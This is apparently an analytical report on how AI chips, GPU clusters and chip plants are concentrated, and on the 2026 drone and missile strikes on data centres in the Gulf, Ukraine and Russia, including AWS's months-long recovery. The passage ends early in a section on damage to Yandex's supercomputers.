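# GPU clusters and chip plants as military targets

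## GPU clusters, chip plants and why there are so few of them

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in a few very large computing sites. Even fewer plants, most of them in Taiwan, make those chips. Armed forces have bombed power stations, refineries and arms factories since the early days of air war, and in 2026 attackers hit data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. Governments, companies and lawyers now have to work out whether computing sites and chip plants are the same kind of target. The answer depends largely on what these places do, who relies on them, and how hard it would be to do their work elsewhere.

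### Accelerators and clusters

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplications and additions, many thousands at a time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller, and its recent GPU families are Hopper and Blackwell. Google has its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022 and that a typical chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

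A single accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model. A GPU cluster links many of them with fast networks so they can work on one task. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the computers with their power and cooling. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes one current design, Fairwater. Each rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds up to 72 Nvidia GPUs, and a further network joins the racks so that hundreds of thousands of GPUs work as one machine. Google Cloud has a network that can join 134,000 TPUs.

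Companies use clusters both to produce models, which is called training, and to run them. During training, software divides a batch of text or other data among the GPUs, and each GPU works out from its share how the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) should change. The GPUs then exchange results, and every copy of the model takes the same update before the next batch begins. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, explains that if any part of this process is slow, the other GPUs sit idle until it finishes. The exchanges are also frequent. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or about one every five seconds, for a hypothetical run a hundred times larger than the biggest at the time.

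Running a finished model, or inference, puts much less demand on the network. Each user's request is a separate job for a modest number of chips, and the user's distance from them hardly matters. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A company with spare chips in Ohio can therefore use them to handle requests that would otherwise have gone to Texas.

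### Why training has favoured very large sites

Signals in optical fibre take about five microseconds to travel a kilometre, which is a long time for chips that have to stay synchronised. Microsoft calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" and builds its Fairwater halls on two storeys to shorten the cables between racks. Dense packing also concentrates heat. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so the operator has to pipe liquid coolant past the chips and build a plant to chill it.

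The choice of site then depends on power. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom, so few countries could power a buildout on that scale. Within the United States, companies have gone to Texas and the Midwest, where natural gas is plentiful and permits are easier to get.

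A large model can be trained across several sites, though a single campus is simpler and probably cheaper. Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The links would need a capacity of six petabits per second, thirty times that of a modern transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most. Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer one campus wherever they could find the power, because each long link adds a possible point of failure and each site needs its own permits.

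Companies are starting to find it hard to keep each training job at a single site. Microsoft, citing the supply of land and power, has connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that both can work on the same job. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes that Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres.

Results are worse without dedicated fibre. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one small language model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same model on a centralised system (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The supercomputers shared no network and used different chips, so the experiment is weak evidence about what Microsoft or Google can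 do over private lines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method that needs less bandwidth between distant sites and copes better with hardware failures. Companies seem to train in one place because it is cheaper and more convenient, and the practice may become even less common.

### Cloud regions and AI sites

Most data centres are not used to train AI. They belong to the cloud, the business of renting out computers over the internet, and they host websites, email, payment systems and company records. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a traditional data centre runs millions of separate applications for many customers, while an AI site runs "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware".

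Cloud companies protect customers by keeping copies of data and services in more than one place. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its network into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to 60 miles apart, close enough to synchronise copies within milliseconds, and AWS designs them so that a power failure, fire, flood, tornado or earthquake will not affect them all at once. AWS does not list military attack among these hazards. An enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach another 60 miles away, and AWS copies data to another region only if the customer arranges it.

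A bank can afford to keep a second copy of its records in a distant region, but a spare training cluster is far more expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Some sites do both kinds of work. Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of capacity, about 500 megawatts of it for AI, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Data Centers 2026*. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, includes two sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in the same group. An attack aimed at the AI computing in such a place also cuts off email and payments. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips inside a building, even when they know its size and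 owner.

### From a design to a working cluster

Nvidia designs the Blackwell GPU in the United States but owns no plant that could make it. It sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In chip plants, called fabs, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers, and print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV lithography machines, and each one weighs about 165 tons.

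The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's data and feeds it to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They ship the memory to TSMC for advanced packaging. TSMC sets the processor and the stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, so they can exchange data far faster than over an ordinary circuit board. Most of this work also happens in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers then mount the finished modules in servers and racks. The largest, Foxconn, is also Taiwanese and has factories in several countries, including Mexico and the United States. An operator, such as the American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, then connects the racks into a cluster.

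Few firms work at each step because the work is so hard to copy. Fabrication approaches the scale of single atoms, and chip designers have found it easier to wait for capacity at TSMC than to learn to make chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then one of memory, which it expects to last through 2027. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took 80 to 85% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging once its capacity had grown, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. They used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, the ones from the most advanced processes in volume production. Phones and personal computers took much of the rest. If wafers ran short, AI firms could outbid phone makers for them, at least for now. They have few other buyers to outbid for packaging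 and memory, because they already take most of the supply.

China has a separate supply chain for AI chips. American export controls cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, and other plants produce its Ascend accelerators, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

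### How concentrated chips and computing are

TSMC sold $122.5 billion of chips in 2025 and Samsung, its closest rival, sold $12.6 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's share of the foundry market had reached a record 72.5%, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. These figures cover all contract-made chips, and production of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI attributes "nearly all" leading-edge AI chips to TSMC and says they are made "primarily in Taiwan", but gives no percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by one Taiwanese foundry.

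TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and it is not the only firm that can make very advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest generation of processes, known as 2 nm, in early 2026, some months before TSMC. Those chips were processors for computers and phones. Other firms do not yet make accelerators in anything like TSMC's volume.

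Computing sites are more numerous than leading-edge fabs, and new ones open all the time. Epoch AI follows 99 AI data centres with satellite images, permits and company statements. These were the largest in November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
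| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed. Epoch AI compares each chip's top rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one, and the last column overstates the number of chips at a site full of Blackwells. The power figures are also estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about four in five of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That ranking, from 6 November, still had Colossus 2 in second place with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

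No single campus holds a large part of the world's AI computing. In late 2025, the 13 big American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* together had about 15% of the capacity chip makers had delivered. Ownership is much more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% between them at the end of that year.

AI computing is also concentrated geographically. Of the computing delivered since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States about 75% and China about 15% in March 2025, but it measured supercomputers rather than chip deliveries, so the two estimates do not show that China's share has fallen. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing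 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, and the smuggled chips alone could amount to a third of China's computing. Chinese sites are also far smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or roughly an eighteenth as many as Colossus 2.

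### Four reasons to attack

A state might attack a data centre or chip plant to hinder its enemy's current military operations, if the enemy's forces depend on the computing or the chips. It might want to damage the enemy's economy, and an ordinary cloud site that serves banks and shops could be a better target for that than a training cluster. If it fears what a rival's next AI model will be able to do, it might try to stop the training or the supply of chips. Or it might attack in retaliation, which is how the Council on Foreign Relations article explains Ukraine's strikes on Yandex after Russia had hit Ukrainian data centres.

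## Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. By October, Russia and Ukraine were also striking each other's data centres. The attackers gave reasons for most of these strikes, but the reasons often poorly matched what the buildings held.

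### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

AWS confirmed late on the Monday that drones had "directly struck" both UAE sites, according to Chan (2026) of the Associated Press. The company reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, suffered damage the same morning.

It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. AWS said a drone had landed nearby. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two researchers at a British defence think tank, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from a think tank in Washington, counts Bahrain as a third site that Iran struck. AWS is best placed to know the damage to its own site, and its account is consistent with a drone that was aimed at the site and missed, or with one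 aimed at something else nearby.

There is much less doubt about the UAE. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the two sites there, since its forces had been hitting Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is an easy target for a Shahed, the attack drone they used. RUSI considers it largely irrelevant to the strategic effect whether the order came from Iran's leaders or from a junior commander acting alone.

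Payments, banking and other business and consumer services failed in the UAE and the wider region. AWS advised customers to move their work to cloud regions outside the conflict, which was easiest for those who already kept copies there. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had resumed work in other regions by then.

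Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, told state media that it had attacked these data centres to find out how far they supported enemy military and intelligence work. It had some grounds for suspicion. RUSI notes that AWS hosts Maven Smart System, American military software built by Palantir, and that both AWS and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

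None of this shows that American or Israeli forces were using the two buildings in the UAE. Cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs, and they can move that work between sites. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whose work ran in the two buildings. If the strikes had visibly hampered American or Israeli forces, Iran would have learned something useful, but it could not have counted on that.

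RUSI's other explanations do not depend on secret knowledge. Gulf governments had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and a burning data centre damages the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. American technology shares also drive much of the US stock market. People who cannot pay for things or reach their bank also find the war hard to ignore.

The next known target was a data centre in Tehran, hit on 11 March. It was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted pay to parts of Iran's armed forces and that the bank's online services stopped working, at least for a time. It does not name the attacker. RUSI says that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran had included physical and cyber attacks on digital infrastructure.

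### Iran's target lists and later strikes

Also on 11 March, a news outlet affiliated with the IRGC published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. CSIS counted six facilities for IBM, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle.

On 31 March the IRGC went further and threatened 18 companies by name. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists them all. Twelve are large technology companies: the chip designers Nvidia and Intel; Apple, Dell, HP, IBM and Cisco, which sell computers or network equipment; and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir, known mainly for software and online services. The other six are the bank JP Morgan, the aircraft maker Boeing, Tesla, GE, Spire Solution and G42. Quartz describes all 18 as American, but G42 is an AI company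 from Abu Dhabi.

After a series of killings that it blamed on the United States and Israel, the IRGC said American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It threatened to destroy one company facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April. It told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces, and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

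Amazon was not on that list, but the next reported strike, on 1 April, was on an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The evidence for this strike is weaker than for the March attacks. Bahrain's interior ministry said its crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company" after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, reports a temporary disruption to services. The IRGC again said it was hitting data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations.

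In July the IRGC claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. This time it presented the strike as retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's public status page, so the extent of any damage is unknown. AWS had been open about the March strikes, but Amazon had refused to discuss the one in April, so its silence in July is weak evidence of whether the data centre was damaged.

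Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus. Its developers first envisaged a ten-square-mile site, and the campus is now reportedly under review. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that if fighting resumed, Iran would target Gulf data centres and the undersea cables connected to them. The threat to the cables matters even to companies with well-defended data centres, because their customers connect through those cables.

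### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russian forces stepped up their attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September. One early strike hit the De Novo data centre in Kyiv. In *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, a military commentator predicted that losing the centre would "significantly affect" the processing of intelligence data.

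Three days of strikes on Kyiv followed, which The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) lists by company:

- On 23 September, Russian strikes damaged data centres that held equipment for the internet providers UTELS and Pavutyna. About 100,000 households had trouble getting online, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. Another provider, Crazy Network, reported damage to a major exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another, and outages as far away as Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi.
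- Overnight into 24 September, strikes destroyed a data centre that housed equipment for the web-hosting company MiroHost and damaged equipment belonging to another host, CityHost.
- On 25 September, Russian attacks damaged data centres run by Cosmonova and Datagroup. Both companies said their staff were unhurt and their customers' data safe, and Datagroup kept its services going from backup sites.

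The attack on 25 September hit Kyiv's Solomianskyi district. It caused deaths and injured seven people, including a child, according to the mayor's figures in TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that at least six Ukrainian data centres were damaged in late September. Strikes also hit infrastructure belonging to Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom, two major Ukrainian telecoms companies.

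Russia's Defence Ministry acknowledged aiming at data centres and said it wanted to disrupt communications used by Ukrainian forces. It also said that Ukrainian military intelligence had been using one of the sites (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). President Volodymyr Zelensky replied that Russia was simply targeting ordinary life.

The Russian claim is possible in principle. RUSI notes that Delta, the software Ukrainian forces use to manage the battlefield, runs on the public cloud. But according to CSIS, Ukraine has spread its data across cloud sites at home and abroad, so destroying a web host in Kyiv would be an unreliable way to stop Delta. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government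 networks. He would have good reason not to disclose such damage, but Russia has offered little evidence for its claim, and the failures that outsiders could observe were civilian.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, thinks Moscow was trying to damage Ukraine's economy. It links the strikes to earlier ones on ports, railways and warehouses, and to a Russian search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after a poor year on the battlefield. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, and their representatives thought Russia probably couldn't shut down the whole network. ISW expected repairs to raise prices for customers.

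Russia has continued the campaign. On the night before 2 December, its drones hit a data centre in the city of Dnipro that Ukrainian forces used to process intelligence and satellite images, according to the Russian Defence Ministry statement in CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). A day later the ministry announced strikes on another data centre in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, and on two large electricity substations in and near the capital. *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области* (2026), from the Russian military television channel Zvezda, repeats the ministry's claim that the Vyshhorod centre also worked for Ukrainian forces. Both accounts of what the data centres did come only from Russia.

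### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK

Ukraine responded in October by attacking Yandex, the company behind much of Russia's online search, email, maps, taxis and food delivery. Drones set fire to its data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night of 7–8 October, and Yandex shut the site down. On 9 October drones hit a second site, in Kaluga. Yandex said this attack had completely disabled several modules, according to ServerNews' *«Железное сердце Яндекса»* (2026). A third site, in Vladimir, went fully offline on 11 October.

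According to Antoniuk, these were three of Yandex's six data centres in Russia and had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026) compares that loss with demand of 150 to 200 megawatts in a Russian market already short of equipment and power.

The effects spread much further than in Ukraine. Users had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and Yandex Pay, and Yandex's voice assistant and connected devices stopped working in some homes. More than a dozen outside services that rented Yandex's computers reportedly had problems too, including retailers, internet providers and the Russian part of TikTok. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company has not said how many lost service.

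After the Vladimir strike, Yandex told its cloud customers to consider other recovery plans and not to rely solely on switching between parts of Yandex's infrastructure. Backup sites had protected Datagroup's customers in Kyiv, but Ukraine had hit half of Yandex's data centres within a few days. Russian state media reported that Yandex had arranged for its competitors Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud to take in affected customers.

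On 14 October, drones hit a data centre at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and, with Yandex, its leading developer of AI. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, quotes the Russian military blogger Alexander Kots, who called this "a great example" of an owner protecting its assets. Services may instead have continued because the site was unfinished. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as under construction, and Russian state media had reported that its main supercomputer would not start work until 2027, so the strike could have done a lot of damage without interrupting service to customers.

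The unfinished work may also explain why two different sites have been called Russia's largest data centre. Reuters describes Balakovo as the largest, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* says it is Kaluga, at 63 megawatts. Both could be right if one counts planned capacity and the other counts operating capacity.

Four days after the Balakovo attack, drones attacked a data centre near St Petersburg owned by VK, the social-media company whose cloud business had agreed to help Yandex's customers. VK said its services were working as usual. CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026) counts it as the fifth Russian data centre attacked in less than two weeks, and also reports an attack on a warehouse of the online retailer Ozon. On 23 October, Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI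 capabilities* (2026) reported persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services.

Zelensky acknowledged the campaign while it was under way. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, saying that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and was still attacking them. He also suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

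### The count so far, and sabotage in Europe

NBC News conservatively estimated that there had been 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British organisation that studies the environmental effects of war, cites that figure and adds that more attacks followed. NBC's count excludes the VK strike on 18 October and the December strikes on Dnipro and Vyshhorod.

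The total of 27 depends on what one counts and is best read as a rough minimum. The damage in Bahrain on 1 March may have been accidental, and the IRGC's claim of destruction there in July is unconfirmed. In Kyiv, several companies can keep equipment in one building, so a list of affected companies could be longer than the list of buildings hit.

CEOBS also discusses a case outside the war zones: on 18 October there were reports of an attempted arson attack at a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, and claims that Russia had commissioned it. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use. If so, the attack was an attempt to cut Ukraine's military supplies, and it is weak evidence about whether Russia wants to burn down European data centres. European governments have blamed Russia and its proxies for other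 suspected sabotage of data infrastructure, including undersea cables.

### Whether March saw the first such attack

RUSI calls the March strikes the first use of kinetic capabilities (weapons that do physical damage) against public cloud infrastructure. Looser versions of the claim that omit "public cloud infrastructure" are wrong. In June 2022, almost four years before Iran attacked AWS, Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres had been among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles.

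War on the Rocks recounts an April 2024 report that Ukrainian hackers, working with the country's security service, had taken down the Russian commercial data centre OwenCloud and erased 300 terabytes of data. The attack reportedly disrupted aerospace, oil, gas and telecoms companies, as well as the Russian military. Because it was a cyberattack, it does not contradict RUSI's claim, but it shows that attacking a data centre to reach its customers was not a new idea in 2026.

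The first deliberate physical attack on a commercial cloud provider may have come in March, but it is hard to be sure. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for four years by then, and a strike on a small hosting company there might have attracted little notice abroad. An attack on an American company with customers across the Gulf was always going to get more attention.

### What the sites held and which motives fit

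A state might attack these sites to hinder enemy forces, damage an economy, stop a rival's AI programme or retaliate. Most of the 2026 cases fit more than one of these motives, and the table gives the most likely one for each case.

| Attack | What the site held | Attacker's stated reason | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE, March | Ordinary cloud services | To learn how far it supported enemy forces | Economic damage and a warning to US allies |
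| Bank Sepah, Tehran, March | Bank systems and military payroll | Unknown | Hindering enemy forces |
| AWS, Bahrain, April and July | Ordinary cloud services | Support for enemy forces; later, retaliation for Darkhovin | Retaliation |
| Kyiv, September | Web hosting and internet providers | To disrupt military communications and intelligence | Economic damage |
| Yandex, Sasovo and Vladimir, October | Cloud services and AI supercomputers | Retaliation | Retaliation and economic damage |
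| Yandex, Kaluga, October | Mainly cloud services | Retaliation | Retaliation and economic damage |
| Sberbank, Balakovo, October | A site for a future AI supercomputer | Retaliation | Retaliation, perhaps also to hold back Russian AI |

The strike on Bank Sepah had the clearest link to an enemy's armed forces, though only because the bank handled their payroll. Iran and Russia both said they were attacking military computing, and may have believed it, but the visible results were failed payments in the UAE and lost internet connections in Kyiv.

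The case for economic damage rests partly on Ukraine's other targets. Benson (2026) points out in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that in the months before October, Ukraine had increasingly attacked infrastructure that Russia's biggest businesses depend on. A data centre fits into a campaign that also includes refineries, ports and Ozon's warehouses.

Only a few of the sites housed AI computing. Two of the strikes hit the sites that reportedly held all three of Yandex's operating supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. Yandex has not said whether any of them were damaged. Reuters thought the October attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The best evidence for that view is the choice of Balakovo, because attacking a half-built site causes little immediate disruption.

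The evidence on the other side is stronger. Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation. Kaluga had no known supercomputer, and VK is mainly a social-media company. There is also little reason to fear Russia's next AI model. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are up to nine months behind the leaders, while a university aligned with the Kremlin has put the gap at three to five years. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020, and the three damaged sites together have less than a tenth of the power that Colossus 2 in Tennessee uses for computing. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race.

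*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported analysts' view that the strikes in the Gulf signalled a new kind of war in which AI plays a growing strategic role. That view fits Iran's threats better than its known targets, which were ordinary cloud sites. Stargate UAE would be a true AI target, and the IRGC has singled out AI companies for blame. However, it complained that their products already help to find people to kill, and did not mention what a future model might be able to do.

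## What a strike on a data centre destroys and how long recovery takes

A strike can stop the computers in a data centre without hitting them, by cutting off their electricity, cooling or network connections. Batteries and diesel generators normally take over when the public grid fails, but they may not help in a fire. After the first strike on AWS in the UAE, the fire brigade shut off the building's power and its generators while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on, according to company notices collected in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026).

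A server that has only lost power will usually restart with its data intact. Chips that lose their cooling normally shut themselves down before the heat ruins them. If the strike has broken only a cable, a pump or a length of pipe, engineers can replace it and have the site running within days, provided they have the parts and can get in safely.

Fire and blast destroy servers and storage drives, and water from hoses or sprinklers can ruin equipment the flames never reached. Structural damage can keep staff away from machines that still work. Smoke damage is harder to judge, because technicians can clean some contaminated circuit boards but have to discard others. AWS's Gulf sites suffered several of these kinds of damage, and the company's estimate of the recovery time grew from hours to months.

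### AWS from March to September

AWS said that objects hit its first UAE data centre at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, "creating sparks and fire". That was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, so some accounts appear to be wrong in placing the attack before dawn.

The UAE region has three availability zones, and for about 17 hours only one of them was down. AWS designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the loss of a whole zone, and S3 kept operating normally during that time. Customers who ran their applications in several zones were unaffected, though extra demand in the two remaining zones made new servers slower to obtain.

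Then a second zone lost power. Many attempts to store or retrieve data failed, and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. The web console they use to manage their systems also became unreliable while they needed it to move their work elsewhere. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure of the usual backups to simultaneous damage at several sites. The two UAE zones failed most of a day apart, but AWS had not restored the first when it lost the second, so the effect was the same.

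AWS could fix part of the problem with software. In a notice of 3 March, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), it described changes that would let its storage and database services run on the equipment that still worked. Later that day customers could save new files and retrieve them, but many older files remained unavailable. AWS said their full recovery depended on "restoring the affected infrastructure".

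The company's forecasts changed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Power and connections in the first UAE zone were several hours away |
| 2 March | Restoring power in the UAE and Bahrain would take "at least a day" |
| 3 March | Recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations in both regions would take several months |
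| 15 September | Some data was beyond recovery; AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 |

AWS made its early estimates, which were mostly about power, while it was still assessing the damage. After 3 March it sent updates directly to affected customers. When drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found that the public page still showed the old notice. On 30 April, in a statement quoted by Developing Telecoms, AWS admitted that it was "currently unable to reliably support customer applications". AWS suspended billing in both regions, although some customers' systems were still working.

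AWS was also trying to make repairs during a war, and a company that expects more drone strikes has good reason to delay installing new servers. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. The outage had lasted more than six months in places by mid-September, but these conditions make it a poor guide to how long it takes to repair a data centre after a single strike.

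AWS announced on 15 September that it had permanently lost everything held only in one of its three UAE zones and everything held only in its Bahrain region, a larger loss than the "two facilities" in the Council on Foreign Relations' account. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that AWS could not restart one site in the UAE and several in Bahrain, where it lists three. The company acknowledged that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

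AWS gave up on the first UAE zone to fail, where it had reported a fire, but was still trying to recover the second, which failed 17 hours after the first. The September notice, which StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* reproduces, does not explain the difference. Fire and water may have done more harm in the first building, but AWS said only that it was "unable to restore access", which could also mean that the drives were intact but nobody could safely enter the building. The same notice lists the third UAE zone as affected, although it had been running normally on 3 March.

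Most customers had recovered well before then by restoring backups in other regions or copying out whatever data they could still reach, according to the AWS statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, restored its services overnight after moving to other AWS regions, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). AWS did not say how many customers lost data permanently.

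Some of those who did may have had legal reasons for keeping no copy abroad. Many countries require banks, hospitals or public bodies to store certain records within their borders, and Christian notes that such rules discourage foreign backups. AWS has only one region in Bahrain, so a customer who had to keep its data in the country could spread copies across that region's zones but not to a second AWS region.

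### Yandex's supercomputers

Much less is known about the damage at Yandex, and the published accounts conflict. T-invariant, an independent science outlet, interviewed four computing specialists soon after the October strikes, and Meduza (2026) published the article in English. All four were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity.

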